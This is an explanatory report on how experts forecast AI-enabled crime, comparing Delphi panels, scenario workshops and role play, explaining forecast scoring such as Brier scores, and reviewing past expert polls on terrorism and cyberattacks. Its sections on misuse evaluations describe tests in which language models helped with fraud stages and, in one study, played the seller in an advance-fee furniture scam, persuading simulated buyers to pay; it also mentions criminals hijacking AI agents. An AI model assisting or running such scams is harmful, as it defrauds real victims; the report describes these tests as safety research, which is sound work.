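# How well experts predict technology-enabled crime, and whom to ask about misuse of AI agents

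## What it means to forecast AI misuse, and how a forecast is checked

Forecasting AI misuse means predicting which crimes people will commit with the help of artificial intelligence, how soon they will do so and how much the technology will help them. Police forces want such forecasts to set priorities. AI companies and government testing bodies need them because they test how useful AI systems are to criminals and cannot test for every crime. They usually rely on one or more experts to say which crimes matter. The best-known method for asking experts about the future goes back to American military research in the 1950s, and much of the arithmetic for scoring their answers comes from weather forecasting.

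The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) uses "misuse" for cases where people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm, as distinct from malfunctions and AI's wider effects on society. Much of the current concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or code. A chatbot can draft a fraudulent email, whereas an agent might also find the addresses, send the emails and answer the replies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes criminals who run their own agents, currently mainly for cyberattacks, from those who hijack other people's agents to access sensitive information.

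A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI system could help someone commit a crime or cause deliberate harm. *VirtualCrime* (2026), for instance, describes eight AI models working through 40 criminal tasks in a fictional simulated world. People wrote those tasks, and a different 40 might have given different scores.

### Where expert judgement enters a test

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, listed every point at which outside experts shaped their test. The team works at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They asked fourteen large language models, AI systems that answer in text, for help with fraud. Anyone testing agents has to make the same decisions, although these models were not agents.

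The team first chose which crimes to test, using incident databases and advice from police and fraud-policy officials. It settled on romance scams, identity theft, and the impersonation of a chief executive to trick staff into sending money. It stopped at three because each one needed expert validation. The test left out document forgery, which figures in 30% of false applications for bank accounts, and fraud with synthetic images and video, which makes up much of the reported AI-related fraud.

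To create the tasks, the team then divided a fraud into six stages, from planning to evading detection and scaling up, and wrote two prompts for each, so a full run consisted of twelve messages to the model. In workshops, the officials checked whether the sequence matched how offenders work and suggested changes. They also reviewed the three kinds of offender the team had imagined: a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group.

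To decide what counts as dangerous, the team and its partners then wrote a six-level scale for how usable an answer was. Level 1 is a refusal, level 2 is generic information, level 4 is material ready for immediate use, and level 6 is a tool that needs hardly any human direction. A parallel scale measured how far an answer went beyond an ordinary web search. The experts supplied examples for the levels and scored sample answers, and a language model then did most of the grading. On usability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On the comparison with web search, 67.5% scored 1 or 2.

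Mai and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline for the web-search figure is the experts' intuition about what a search would turn up, and that nobody ran the searches to check. If the experts overestimate how easily a fraudster can find such material, a useful answer will look generic to them and the model will look safer than it is.

A test's scores can also depend on one person's judgement. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play the seller in a common online scam, in which the buyer of "free" furniture pays for delivery in advance and receives nothing. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, ranging from credulous to guarded. Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying in advance. Squire then rated each model from 0 to 4 by the number of buyer types who paid at least 60% of the time, though nothing in the data shows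 that a model becomes dangerous at 60%. Kimi got the guarded buyer to pay in 63% of conversations and earned a 4, but would have earned a 3 if the cutoff had been 65%. DeepSeek, at 50% with the same buyer, earned a 3, and a 50% cutoff would have raised that to a 4. Squire notes that with only 30 conversations per buyer, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way.

Officials who commission such tests often want to know the uplift, which is how much having the AI system increases a person's success at a task. If 20 of 50 people can complete a task without the system and 30 of another 50 can do so with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group of people without the system. Mai and colleagues used expert intuition instead of a comparison group, and Squire measured the models' willingness to run the scam rather than uplift.

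### Three ways of asking experts

Structured expert elicitation is any method of asking experts for judgements that follows a fixed procedure to record, compare and combine their answers. Because the procedure is fixed, another team can repeat the exercise with other experts and see whether it gets a similar result.

The best-known procedure is the Delphi panel, in which experts anonymously answer the same questionnaire over two or three rounds. Between rounds, the organisers send each expert a summary of the answers without names, which may include the median, the spread and the reasons behind outlying views. The experts can then change their answers or keep them. After the last round, the organisers use a statistic of the final answers, often the median, as the group's opinion.

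Each of these features is meant to correct a fault of ordinary meetings. Dalkey (1969), who helped develop the procedure at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, named three of these faults in *The Delphi Method*. The person who talks most sways the group, although talkativeness has little to do with knowledge. Much of the discussion serves the participants' interests rather than the problem. People also conform to the majority. Anonymity and written feedback are meant to reduce all three faults.

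The median is a reasonable summary of a group's forecasts because it is always at least as close to the truth as half the experts' answers. If the true answer lies above the median, every expert who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is, and the same holds in reverse. When the answers fall on both sides of the truth, the median generally does better than this minimum. The guarantee is still weak, since half the experts may be badly wrong. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that answers also tend to converge from round to round, but a group can converge on a mistake.

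In practice, the procedure is hard to carry out in full. Loyens, Maesschalck and Bouckaert (2011), in *Delphi in Criminal Justice Policy*, describe a panel they helped the Belgian Federal Police run in 2006 and 2007 on the future of crime. The organisers approached about 27 outside experts, and 14 answered the first questionnaire. Their answers filled a 50-page anonymous summary. When the organisers asked for comments on it, three of the outside experts and six people from the police replied, and none of them criticised anyone else's view. The exercise ended with two face-to-face workshops, where more people took part but were no longer anonymous. A reader of the final result would want to know that so few people took part in the feedback round, because that round is what makes a Delphi more than a survey.

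In one variant, the parallel Delphi, two panels with different kinds of expert answer the same questions separately, so that the organisers can see where, say, investigators and offenders disagree. Other procedures, such as the IDEA protocol, let experts discuss their first estimates before they make a second one in private.

A scenario workshop is a meeting at which participants imagine possible futures in detail and often rank the threats in them. They usually start from forces already changing society, ask what crimes those forces could make easier, and write stories with offenders, victims and methods based on the answers. Some groups instead start from a worst case and work backwards through the events that would have to lead to it. The Belgian project used a small version of this method before its Delphi. Five people met in two workshops, picked out driving forces such as migration,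 ageing and new technology, and sketched crime trends that might follow from each. Their choices set the agenda for the later participants. A workshop lets participants build on one another's ideas better than a questionnaire does, but the loudest participants can dominate and people can feel pressure to agree.

In practitioner-led red-teaming, people with working knowledge of a crime play the offender. The organisers give them a criminal goal and access to the system under test, record what they try, and judge how far they get. The participants may discover a use that no one had thought to list. The UK's AI Security Institute also has experts simulate crimes, and these simulations feed into its automated tests, according to its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*

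These methods produce different kinds of results. A Delphi panel can give a probability, such as a 30% chance that a named crime occurs by a named year, but only if the organisers ask for one. Many organisers instead ask panellists to rate how serious or how likely a threat is on a scale of one to five, which produces a ranking. A scenario workshop produces a list of possibilities, sometimes ranked. If a scenario never happens, that doesn't prove the participants were wrong to call it possible. Red-teaming shows that a particular person did a particular thing with a particular system. This proves that it can be done, but doesn't show how many criminals will try it. A failed attempt is less conclusive, because a more skilled person might have succeeded.

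### Hits, misses and probabilities

The simplest way to check a forecast is to count hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a forecast threat that occurred, a miss is a threat that occurred without being forecast, and a false alarm is a forecast threat that did not occur. Meteorologists tally these in a four-cell table, as in EUMeTrain's *What is a contingency table?*, a training page for forecasters. The fourth cell is for events that were neither forecast nor observed. Suppose a panel names 100 threats, ten of them occur, and so do two that the panel did not name. The panel has ten hits, 90 false alarms and two misses.

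| | Threat occurs | Threat does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Panel named it | 10 hits | 90 false alarms |
| Panel did not name it | 2 misses | no count possible |

The panel can be scored with two ratios from lecture slides by the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (2018). The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of threats that occurred, which is 10 of 12, or 83%. The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of threats forecast, which is 90 of 100, or 90%. Quoting only the hit rate makes the panel look excellent even though most of its warnings were false alarms, and the panel could have raised that rate further just by naming more threats.

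The cell is empty because nobody can count the crimes that no one imagined and no one committed, whereas a weather forecaster can count the days without rain. Without that count, researchers can't calculate the false alarm *rate*, a separate measure that the Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* defines as false alarms relative to all non-events. They can get around this by fixing a list of threats beforehand and having the experts rate every one.

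Ratings also show whether the experts can rank threats that will materialise above those that will not, an ability called discrimination. For choosing what to test, discrimination matters more than the length of the list. Suppose the same panel had marked 20 of its 100 threats as the most likely, and eight of the ten that occurred were among them. A tester with time for only 20 evaluations would then have caught eight of the 12 crimes, with 12 wasted tests instead of 90.

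When experts state probabilities, a finer measure is available. The Brier score for one yes-or-no event is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 30% forecast of an event that does not occur scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If the event does occur, the same forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so scores on the original scale run from 0 to 2 and are double those of the one-event form.

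Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something they did not believe. If an expert privately thinks the chance is q but writes down p, the score the expert should expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better. The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. An expert who believes 30% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for writing 30%, but 0.30 for writing 0% to sound decisive.

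Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the threats that an expert puts at 10%, about one in ten should occur. Discrimination is the ability to separate the threats that will occur from those that won't. An expert who gives each of the 100 threats a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, since ten occur, but hasn't identified which ten are more likely. The average Brier score is 0.09. An expert who gives 40% to the 20 likeliest threats and 2.5% to the other 80 is also calibrated if eight and two of them occur, and gets a better score of 0.0675. A score means little without a comparison, because when most threats never occur, an expert can get a respectable score by giving them all low probabilities, without knowing which are more likely.

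A forecast for 2030 cannot be scored until 2030. Organisers can test the experts sooner by adding seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn. Dalkey's 1969 study used only questions of this kind, asking students to estimate the kind of facts found in an almanac. Organisers can also put the same questions to superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts in earlier tournaments proved accurate, to see whether subject knowledge improves the forecasts.

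### Why crime forecasts are hard to check

These calculations assume that someone can determine whether the event happened. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found little evidence of how accurate forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead have been. Many were too imprecise to judge, the facts needed to judge the others were often hard to find, and forecasters had rarely stated their confidence as a number.

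Crime forecasts are often too vague to check. "Criminals will make greater use of AI in fraud" cannot fail, because one more case would satisfy it. A made-up forecast that could fail is "By the end of 2028, a court in the United Kingdom will convict someone of a fraud in which an AI agent conducted the whole conversation with the victim." It specifies a place, a deadline and an event that would appear in public records. Without the deadline, it could never be proved wrong, because the conviction might still come later. But a forecast this precise can miss the broader trend, since such fraud may become common years before any court convicts someone of it.

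Some expert forecasts name crimes that are already under way, and counting these as correct predictions gives the panel credit for describing the present. The Belgian police wanted both current and future problems covered, which makes sense for planning but makes it harder to count later how many predictions came true. To check forecasts fairly, evaluators have to establish what was already happening when the experts answered, and either score those items separately or ask a harder question about them, such as how much they will grow.

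A warning about crime can also prevent the crime it predicts, because police, banks and AI companies respond to it. The Belgian panel looked ahead to the years up to 2011, and its results were to inform the police plan for 2008 to 2011. If the plan worked, some of the predicted crime would not have appeared, and a simple tally would count the most useful warnings as false alarms. But any forecaster whose predicted threat did not appear can claim that the warning prevented it. That claim is credible only if someone can identify the countermeasure and show evidence that it had an effect.

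Unreported crime also makes forecasts hard to check. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on AI-enabled crime remain scarce, and that people and institutions often keep quiet about it out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Most of the evidence comes from databases of individual incidents. A forecast can therefore come true and still look like a false alarm, and a rise in reported incidents may partly reflect more reporting. Even a reported crime may not show whether a forecast was right, because Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely specify which AI model the offender used. A victim of a romance scam may never learn whether a person or an AI agent wrote the messages, and the police will record a romance scam either way.

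## How Delphi, scenarios and role play score when the answers are known

Because crime forecasts are hard to check, most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from other subjects. Researchers have tried Delphi panels on questions with known answers, scenario exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan, and role play on disputes that had already ended. Two large polls of experts on catastrophic attacks have also passed their deadlines, so anyone can now compare the experts' answers with what happened.

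### Delphi panels against meetings and averages

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments that had compared Delphi with other ways of getting an opinion from a group. Some compared it with ordinary discussion groups, and others with "statistical groups", whose members never communicate and whose individual answers researchers combine, for instance by averaging. Delphi did better than statistical groups in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

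The evidence that Delphi beats a plain average is fairly strong, but the evidence that it beats a meeting, which is the usual reason for choosing it, rests on only a few studies. If Delphi made no difference and each study without a tie were a coin toss, it would beat a plain average in at least 12 of 14 studies less than 1% of the time, but it would beat a meeting in at least five of six about 11% of the time. The tallies also don't show the size of the gain, because a study in which Delphi barely won counts as much as one in which it halved the error.

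Comparing Delphi with statistical groups helps to explain where the gain comes from, because the first round of a Delphi panel is itself a statistical group in which everyone answers alone. If the final answers are better than the first ones, the improvement must come from the later rounds, when the experts see a summary and reconsider.

Agreement alone doesn't produce that improvement. Suppose five experts estimate how many of a bank's customers will fall for a new fraud next year, when the true number will be 100. They answer 20, 40, 60, 90 and 100, so the median is 60. The organisers tell them the median and everyone moves halfway towards it, to 40, 50, 60, 75 and 80. The experts now agree more closely, but the median is still 60. If instead the organisers also pass on the reasoning of the expert who said 100, which is that the fraudsters already have the bank's customer list, two of the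 others might find it convincing and raise their original answers from 40 to 70 and from 60 to 85. The median would then rise to 85.

So a second round helps only if badly informed panelists change their answers more than well informed ones, and they are more likely to do so if they can see why someone disagrees with them. The exchange of reasons therefore seems to be the most valuable part of the procedure, though Rowe and Wright's tallies cannot prove it. This exchange was also the weakest part of the Belgian police panel.

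Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures. An organiser who prefers a different fixed procedure, such as one that allows discussion between two private estimates, probably loses little. Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea in important ways, so its results are hard to generalise. Specialists, for instance, have more to tell one another than Dalkey's students had about almanac facts, which could make the feedback more useful, but they may also share the same training and blind spots. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that there are few validation studies and that researchers often don't report the relevant conditions, so a reader may not know whether the panellists in a given study saw any reasons.

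### Scenarios that add up to more than 100%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known tests of scenario exercises. He collected political experts' forecasts for many years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His main finding was that "foxes", open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. The scenario experiments produced an exception, which the economist Bryan Caplan described on Econlib (2006).

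When Tetlock asked political experts to imagine a range of scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, their forecasts became less accurate because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Consultants had long sold such exercises as a cure for overconfidence, arguing that clients who imagine several detailed futures will stop betting everything on one. Before the exercise, the probabilities that each expert gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome must occur. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned did worst, while the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them.

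Experts give an outcome a higher probability after imagining it in detail, partly because a vague possibility is easy to underrate. Listing the ways Canada could break up, for example, reminds an expert of routes that the first estimate may have left out. The expert then gives each route a modest probability, but while thinking about one route, it is difficult to remember the others and lower their probabilities to compensate.

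Detail also makes a story more convincing while making it less likely. In one of Tetlock's illustrations, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. The story comes true only if all of these events happen. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Someone who finds each step plausible can easily conclude that the whole story is probable.

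An invented example shows how the total grows. A fraud expert puts the chance of a very large theft from a bank next year at 20%. The expert then attends a workshop where participants write detailed stories about four ways the first such theft could happen.

| What happens next year | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| No very large theft | 80% | 75% |
| First theft uses a cloned voice | | 12% |
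| First theft uses the bank's own hijacked AI agent | | 11% |
| First theft uses a bribed employee | | 9% |
| First theft uses false invoices | | 8% |
| Any very large theft | 20% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 115% |

Even if the organisers notice the error and divide every figure by 1.15 to bring the total back to 100%, the expert's estimate of the chance of a theft would be about 35%, up from 20%. The expert has learned nothing new about banks or thieves. If no theft occurs, the expert's Brier score is 0.12 instead of 0.04. A fifth story would probably have raised the estimate further.

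Tetlock's results cover only two topics. They concern the probabilities people give after a scenario exercise, and have little bearing on whether the exercise helps them think of threats they had missed. A workshop may be useful for listing possible crimes but bad for judging how likely they are. The danger of misjudging likelihood is greatest with open-minded specialists, the people an organiser would most like to invite, because they know enough to make almost any story plausible. One easy precaution is to collect participants' probabilities privately before the storytelling starts.

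### Thinking about a role and acting it out

Role play has the most striking results of the three methods. As Armstrong (2001) describes it in *Role Playing*, an organiser asks people to play the parties to a real conflict and uses their decisions as the forecast. The players should somewhat resemble the people they represent, and the situation should match the real one in its main features. Armstrong reported that 56% of 143 predictions made this way were correct.

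*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compared role play with two alternatives on eight real conflicts. The conflicts included a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates, a strike by American football players, a hostile takeover bid, and an employee's complaint about a pay grade. Green disguised the names and discarded the answers of anyone who recognised the case. Participants picked what happened from a short list of possible decisions, and a random choice would have been right 28% of the time.

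Some participants were students who read the description and chose an answer. Others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. In the role-play condition, students acted out the dispute as the people involved, and Green treated the decision they reached as their forecast. Before publishing the results, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 30% for students using their own judgement, 40% for role play and 50% for game theorists.

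The game theorists were right 31% of the time, the same as the students who only read the description, while the role players were right 62% of the time. Neither experience nor spending longer on the problem helped the game theorists. Those with less than five years of experience were right in 38% of their forecasts, and the others in 29%.

Many advisers recommend a simpler technique, imagining oneself in the other side's position. Green and Armstrong (2009) tested this in *Role thinking*, using nine conflicts, with 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. Both groups did little better than chance.

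| Method | Study | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | both | | 28% |
| Students' own judgement | Green | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists' judgement | Green | 101 | 31% |
| Experts thinking about the roles | Green and Armstrong | 101 | 31% |
| Students thinking about the roles | Green and Armstrong | 107 | 33% |
| Students acting out the roles | Green | 105 | 62% |

The contrast between thinking about a role and acting it out suggests that the gain comes from the interaction. The outcome of a dispute depends on moves and replies. In a role play, the other players supply the replies. Someone working alone has to guess each one, and an early mistake carries into every later guess.

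Role plays forecast the outcome more accurately than game theorists did in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally accurate, the chance of that happening would be 1 in 256. The size of the advantage varied. In the Euphrates dispute, 90% of the role plays and 75% of the game theorists' forecasts were right, whereas in a protest by Dutch artists the figures were 29% and 6%. Combining the forecasts widened the gap. When Green took the most common answer for each conflict, the role plays' answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts and the game theorists' in three.

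But role play needs more people. When Green tested the pay dispute material, ten role plays took 50 students, or five per forecast. Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample. He drew up most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, which a forecaster of future events can't do. There was also no sign that the game theorists had built formal models. Green found no comparable research by anyone other than himself and Armstrong, so a result this surprising needs confirmation from researchers who did not develop the method.

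The results give some support to practitioner-led red-teaming, in which people act, as the role players did, instead of only imagining. An expert who only tries to think like a fraudster is doing something close to the exercise that failed. But the successful role players were students with no special knowledge of the disputes, so these experiments can't show that experienced practitioners would do better than novices.

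### Eighty-five experts on weapons of mass destruction

Most polls of experts use none of these procedures. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 returned it. They answered once and did not see one another's reasons. Lugar published the results in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) and cautioned that the survey was not a scientific poll of the field.

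Lugar asked for the probability of four kinds of attack within five years and within ten. The nuclear question was about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". The biological question was about "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", and the chemical question had almost the same wording. The radiological question was about a terrorist attack that "affects a major portion of a city" with a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material.

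| Kind of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of these attacks had occurred almost two decades later. The sarin attack that killed hundreds of people at Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013 does not count, because Lugar's question covered only terrorists, and the United States and several other governments blamed the Syrian government. One respondent called the findings pessimistic as early as December 2009, in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk that republished some of the forecasts.

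A single decade without a nuclear attack is weak evidence against the experts' forecast of 29.2%, which left a 70.8% chance that no attack would happen. A sceptic who had put the risk at 1% would have given an attack-free decade a 99% chance, so the outcome was about 1.4 times as likely on the sceptic's view as on the experts'. A reader who thought in 2005 that the experts and the sceptic were equally likely to be right should now give the sceptic a 58% chance. The outcome ruled out only the forecasts of the four respondents who had answered 100%.

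In a related calculation, meant as an illustration, Booker and colleagues started with the full spread of answers and updated it to account for the absence of attacks. This lowered the average ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack from 29.2% to 23.2%.

The test becomes stricter with more forecasts and more time. If the average ten-year estimates were correct and the four risks were independent, the chance of seeing no attack of any kind in ten years was about 20%. Lugar pointed out that the risks are not independent. If one attack would make others more likely, the chance of seeing none is higher than 20%, so even the absence of all four kinds of attack is not decisive evidence against the estimates. If the average five-year estimates had stayed right for four periods in a row, the chance of twenty years without any attack would have been about 2%. That is much stronger evidence that the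 estimates were too high, but the calculation extends them well beyond the ten years Lugar asked about.

Booker and colleagues judge the experts' predictions to be poor and argue that nearly all the experts should have answered below about 10%. The absence of attacks doesn't support such a strict standard. By Booker and colleagues' own arithmetic, a 15% risk in each five-year period leaves a 52% chance of no attacks in twenty years, so an expert who answered 15% may have been right.

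The questions about new nuclear powers allow a firmer verdict, because the experts had to give a number of countries. They expected an average of 1.8 new nuclear-armed states within five years and 4.0 within ten. For the ten-year question, 60 of the 77 who answered said between two and five, nine said more than five and eight said fewer than two. The only country to join the nuclear powers since then is North Korea, which carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006. At least 69 of the 77 were therefore too high, even though Lugar had noted how closely the experts agreed on this question. Because nearly all of them erred in the same direction, a Delphi panel that fed back only the median would hardly have helped them.

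The attack estimates, by contrast, varied widely, from 0% to 100% on the ten-year nuclear question. Booker and colleagues found an unusual cluster of answers between 50% and 59%. Across all eight attack questions, 12.3% of answers were in that range, compared with 4.5% in the range just below and 3.7% in the one just above. They suspect that many respondents wrote exactly 50%, and take the cluster as a sign of uncertainty. An answer of 50% raises the average for a rare event by the same amount whether the respondent believes it or means "I don't know".

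The choice of experts may also have pushed the estimates up. Lugar had helped to create the main American programme for securing former Soviet weapons, and he chose specialists whose opinions he valued. Of the 84 who answered a question about their own country's spending on preventing the spread of such weapons, 66 said it was too low and none said it was too high. People who worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, and some critics cited by Booker and colleagues say that specialists gain standing and funding when a threat looks large. Both points are reasons to include people from outside the field, though they don't show that any particular answer was wrong.

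Readers largely ignored Lugar's caution. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey and classed only 14 as critical of its methods or results. Of the 94 that quoted figures from it, 37 gave an average or median, while 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of some attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten, but did not explain the calculation. Treating the four median estimates as independent gives similar figures, 48% and 67%, but Lugar had ruled out that method.

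Asking the respondents why their forecasts failed might not explain much. According to a review of Tetlock's book by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, experts whose forecasts fail often say that they were wrong only about the timing, that the event nearly happened, or that they were unlucky. Any of these may be true of a nuclear attack that did not occur. An organiser can limit such defences by asking the experts beforehand what early signs they would expect if they were right, such as seizures of stolen nuclear material.

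### A major cyberattack by 2025

The second poll is closer to computer crime. The Pew Research Center and Elon University first asked experts about the future of cyberattacks in 2004, according to Pew's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014). They asked again between November 2013 and January 2014. Elon University's *Networking everything magnifies vulnerabilities and dangers* gives the later question, which was whether, by 2025, "a major cyber attack" would have caused "widespread harm to a nation's security" and to its capacity to "defend itself and its people". Widespread harm meant "significant loss of life" or losses, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars".

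Next TV's *Pew: Many Internet Experts Predict Major Cyber Attack* reports that 61% of 1,642 respondents predicted a major cyber attack and 39% did not. The respondents were internet experts and other highly engaged users, not a random sample of any profession. In their explanations, most expected more attacks, but Pew Research Center reports that many thought countermeasures would generally contain the damage. Some thought the threat of retaliation would deter states, as it had in the Cold War, and others thought the danger was exaggerated.

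The 61% is the share of people who answered yes, presumably because they thought a major attack more likely than not. It is not the group's average estimate of the probability. If everyone who said yes thought the chance was 60%, and everyone who said no thought it was 40%, the average estimate was 52%. If those who said yes thought it was 95%, and the others still thought it was 40%, the average was 74%. The organisers did not ask for probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the group or check its calibration.

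Although the question set a deadline and a dollar figure, it isn't clear which side was right. The closest candidate is probably NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017 and that spread to companies around the world. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion, which falls short of "tens of billions", and the losses were spread over many countries. On a strict reading, the event did not happen and the majority was wrong. But someone who counted the theft of trade secrets over several years as one attack could reach the dollar threshold, and the organisers did not say whether that was allowed or who would decide.

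Even if the strict reading is right, the result doesn't show that the 39% understood cyberattacks better. Some may have answered no because they expected defences to hold, and others because they thought the threat was exaggerated from the start. More detailed questions, such as how many attacks would cost over $1 billion, might have distinguished these two views.

### What changes when offenders adapt

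Crime is in one respect easier to forecast than nuclear terrorism, because much of it is common. An organiser can ask experts about many offences over one or two years, instead of a single catastrophe over ten, and so learn far more about their accuracy. Suppose a panel gives each of 20 unrelated new frauds a 30% chance of appearing within a year, and none appears. If the forecasts were right, that would happen less than once in a thousand times, whereas a single fraud with the same forecast would not appear 70% of the time.

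The results for Delphi probably carry over best to questions that someone on the panel already has information about. An investigator may have seen a new method in three cases that have not reached court, and a bank's fraud team may know how much money it has cost. A second round can spread that knowledge. It can help less when the answer depends on something offenders have not yet decided or invented, because the panellists can then share only general knowledge about how offenders behave. Closer agreement may then mean only that they have made the same guess.

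Role play seems better suited to predicting opponents who respond to each other, since Green's experiments used disputes of that kind. But those disputes had a few identifiable parties, and the forecasters chose from a handful of possible decisions. A new type of fraud can come from any of thousands of people, most of whose ideas fail. Others copy an idea once it works, so what the typical offender decides may matter less than the rare idea that succeeds.

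If 1,000 fraudsters each independently have a one-in-200 chance of discovering a certain trick, the chance that at least one discovers it is over 99%. If an organiser runs ten role plays, each with the same chance of producing the trick, the chance of seeing it even once is about 5%. Taking the most common result, which worked so well for Green, would then discard the trick even if one of the role plays produced it. To find new crimes, an organiser needs many varied attempts and has to keep the unusual results. The most common result may still be a good guide to how a known gang will respond to a known demand or obstacle.

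The inflated probabilities that Tetlock found are likely in crime workshops too, because they come from how people judge detailed stories. A workshop usually spends far more time on how an offence could succeed than on why offenders might ignore it. For example, a fraudster who already makes money from simple text messages may see no reason to switch to a more elaborate method. If organisers want probabilities from a workshop, participants should examine such reasons in as much detail as the attack itself.

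Adaptation also limits how long a forecast stays useful. If a bank blocks one kind of payment, offenders may move to another within weeks, and a forecast based on the old controls no longer describes their options. Experts can allow for this by giving two probabilities, one assuming the bank adds a named control and one assuming it does not. Only the forecast whose assumption turns out to be true can be scored.

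## Police and hackers asked separately, 1995 and 2022

Police officers mostly learn about computer crime from victims' reports, while hackers know from practice which attacks work. A parallel Delphi, which surveys each group separately, can show whether this leads them to expect different crimes. *Future of High-Technology Crime* (Coutorie, 1995) reports one with nine people from law enforcement and seven highly skilled hackers, some of whom had broken the law. Both panels answered questionnaires about high-technology crime in general and the technologies they thought would cause the police most trouble.

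The police panel expected offenders to use computers mainly as tools, rather than to attack stored information. The hackers thought computers and stored data were more likely to be the target. Someone who emails false invoices uses a computer as a tool, while someone who breaks into a company's network to copy its customer list is attacking a target. Another researcher, Carter, used both categories in a classification of computer crime from the same year, according to *The future of netcrime now* (Morris, 2004), a study for the British Home Office.

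Despite this disagreement, both panels recommended training and recruitment. A police force that accepted this advice might still not know whether to teach its officers to trace money or to examine a damaged network.

The panels were so small that the gap between them could partly be due to chance. Suppose that seven of the nine police and two of the seven hackers expected computers to be mainly tools. Distributing those nine answers at random among the sixteen people would give the police at least seven about 7% of the time. Feedback may also have widened the gap. In a parallel Delphi, panellists usually see only their own group's answers between rounds, so each group may move towards its own consensus.

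### Fraud and ransomware since 1995

The police panel was right that computers would become a major tool for crime. The Office for National Statistics estimates from a household survey that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, and 817,000 incidents of computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses. In the year to March 2017, the first with comparable figures, the estimates were about 3.4 million and 1.8 million, so fraud has gone from about twice as common as computer misuse to more than five times as common. Fraud also accounts for most of the losses that Americans report to the FBI.

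These figures exaggerate the police panel's success, because some of the frauds did not involve computers and the survey leaves out crimes against businesses. In a separate survey cited by the Office for National Statistics, 19% of businesses and 14% of charities had suffered at least one cybercrime in the past year.

Ransomware attacks, the crime that best supports the hackers' view, also mainly affect businesses and public bodies. The attacker uses software to lock or steal a victim's data, then demands payment. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) collects reports that American financial institutions send to the US Treasury. The institutions reported about $2.4 billion in ransomware payments over the nine years to the end of 2021 and more than $2.1 billion over the next three, so the yearly average rose from about $270 million to $700 million.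 FinCEN also gives a lower total for the earlier period, $1.56 billion, which would make the rise steeper. The totals include attempted payments and leave out any payments that no institution reported.

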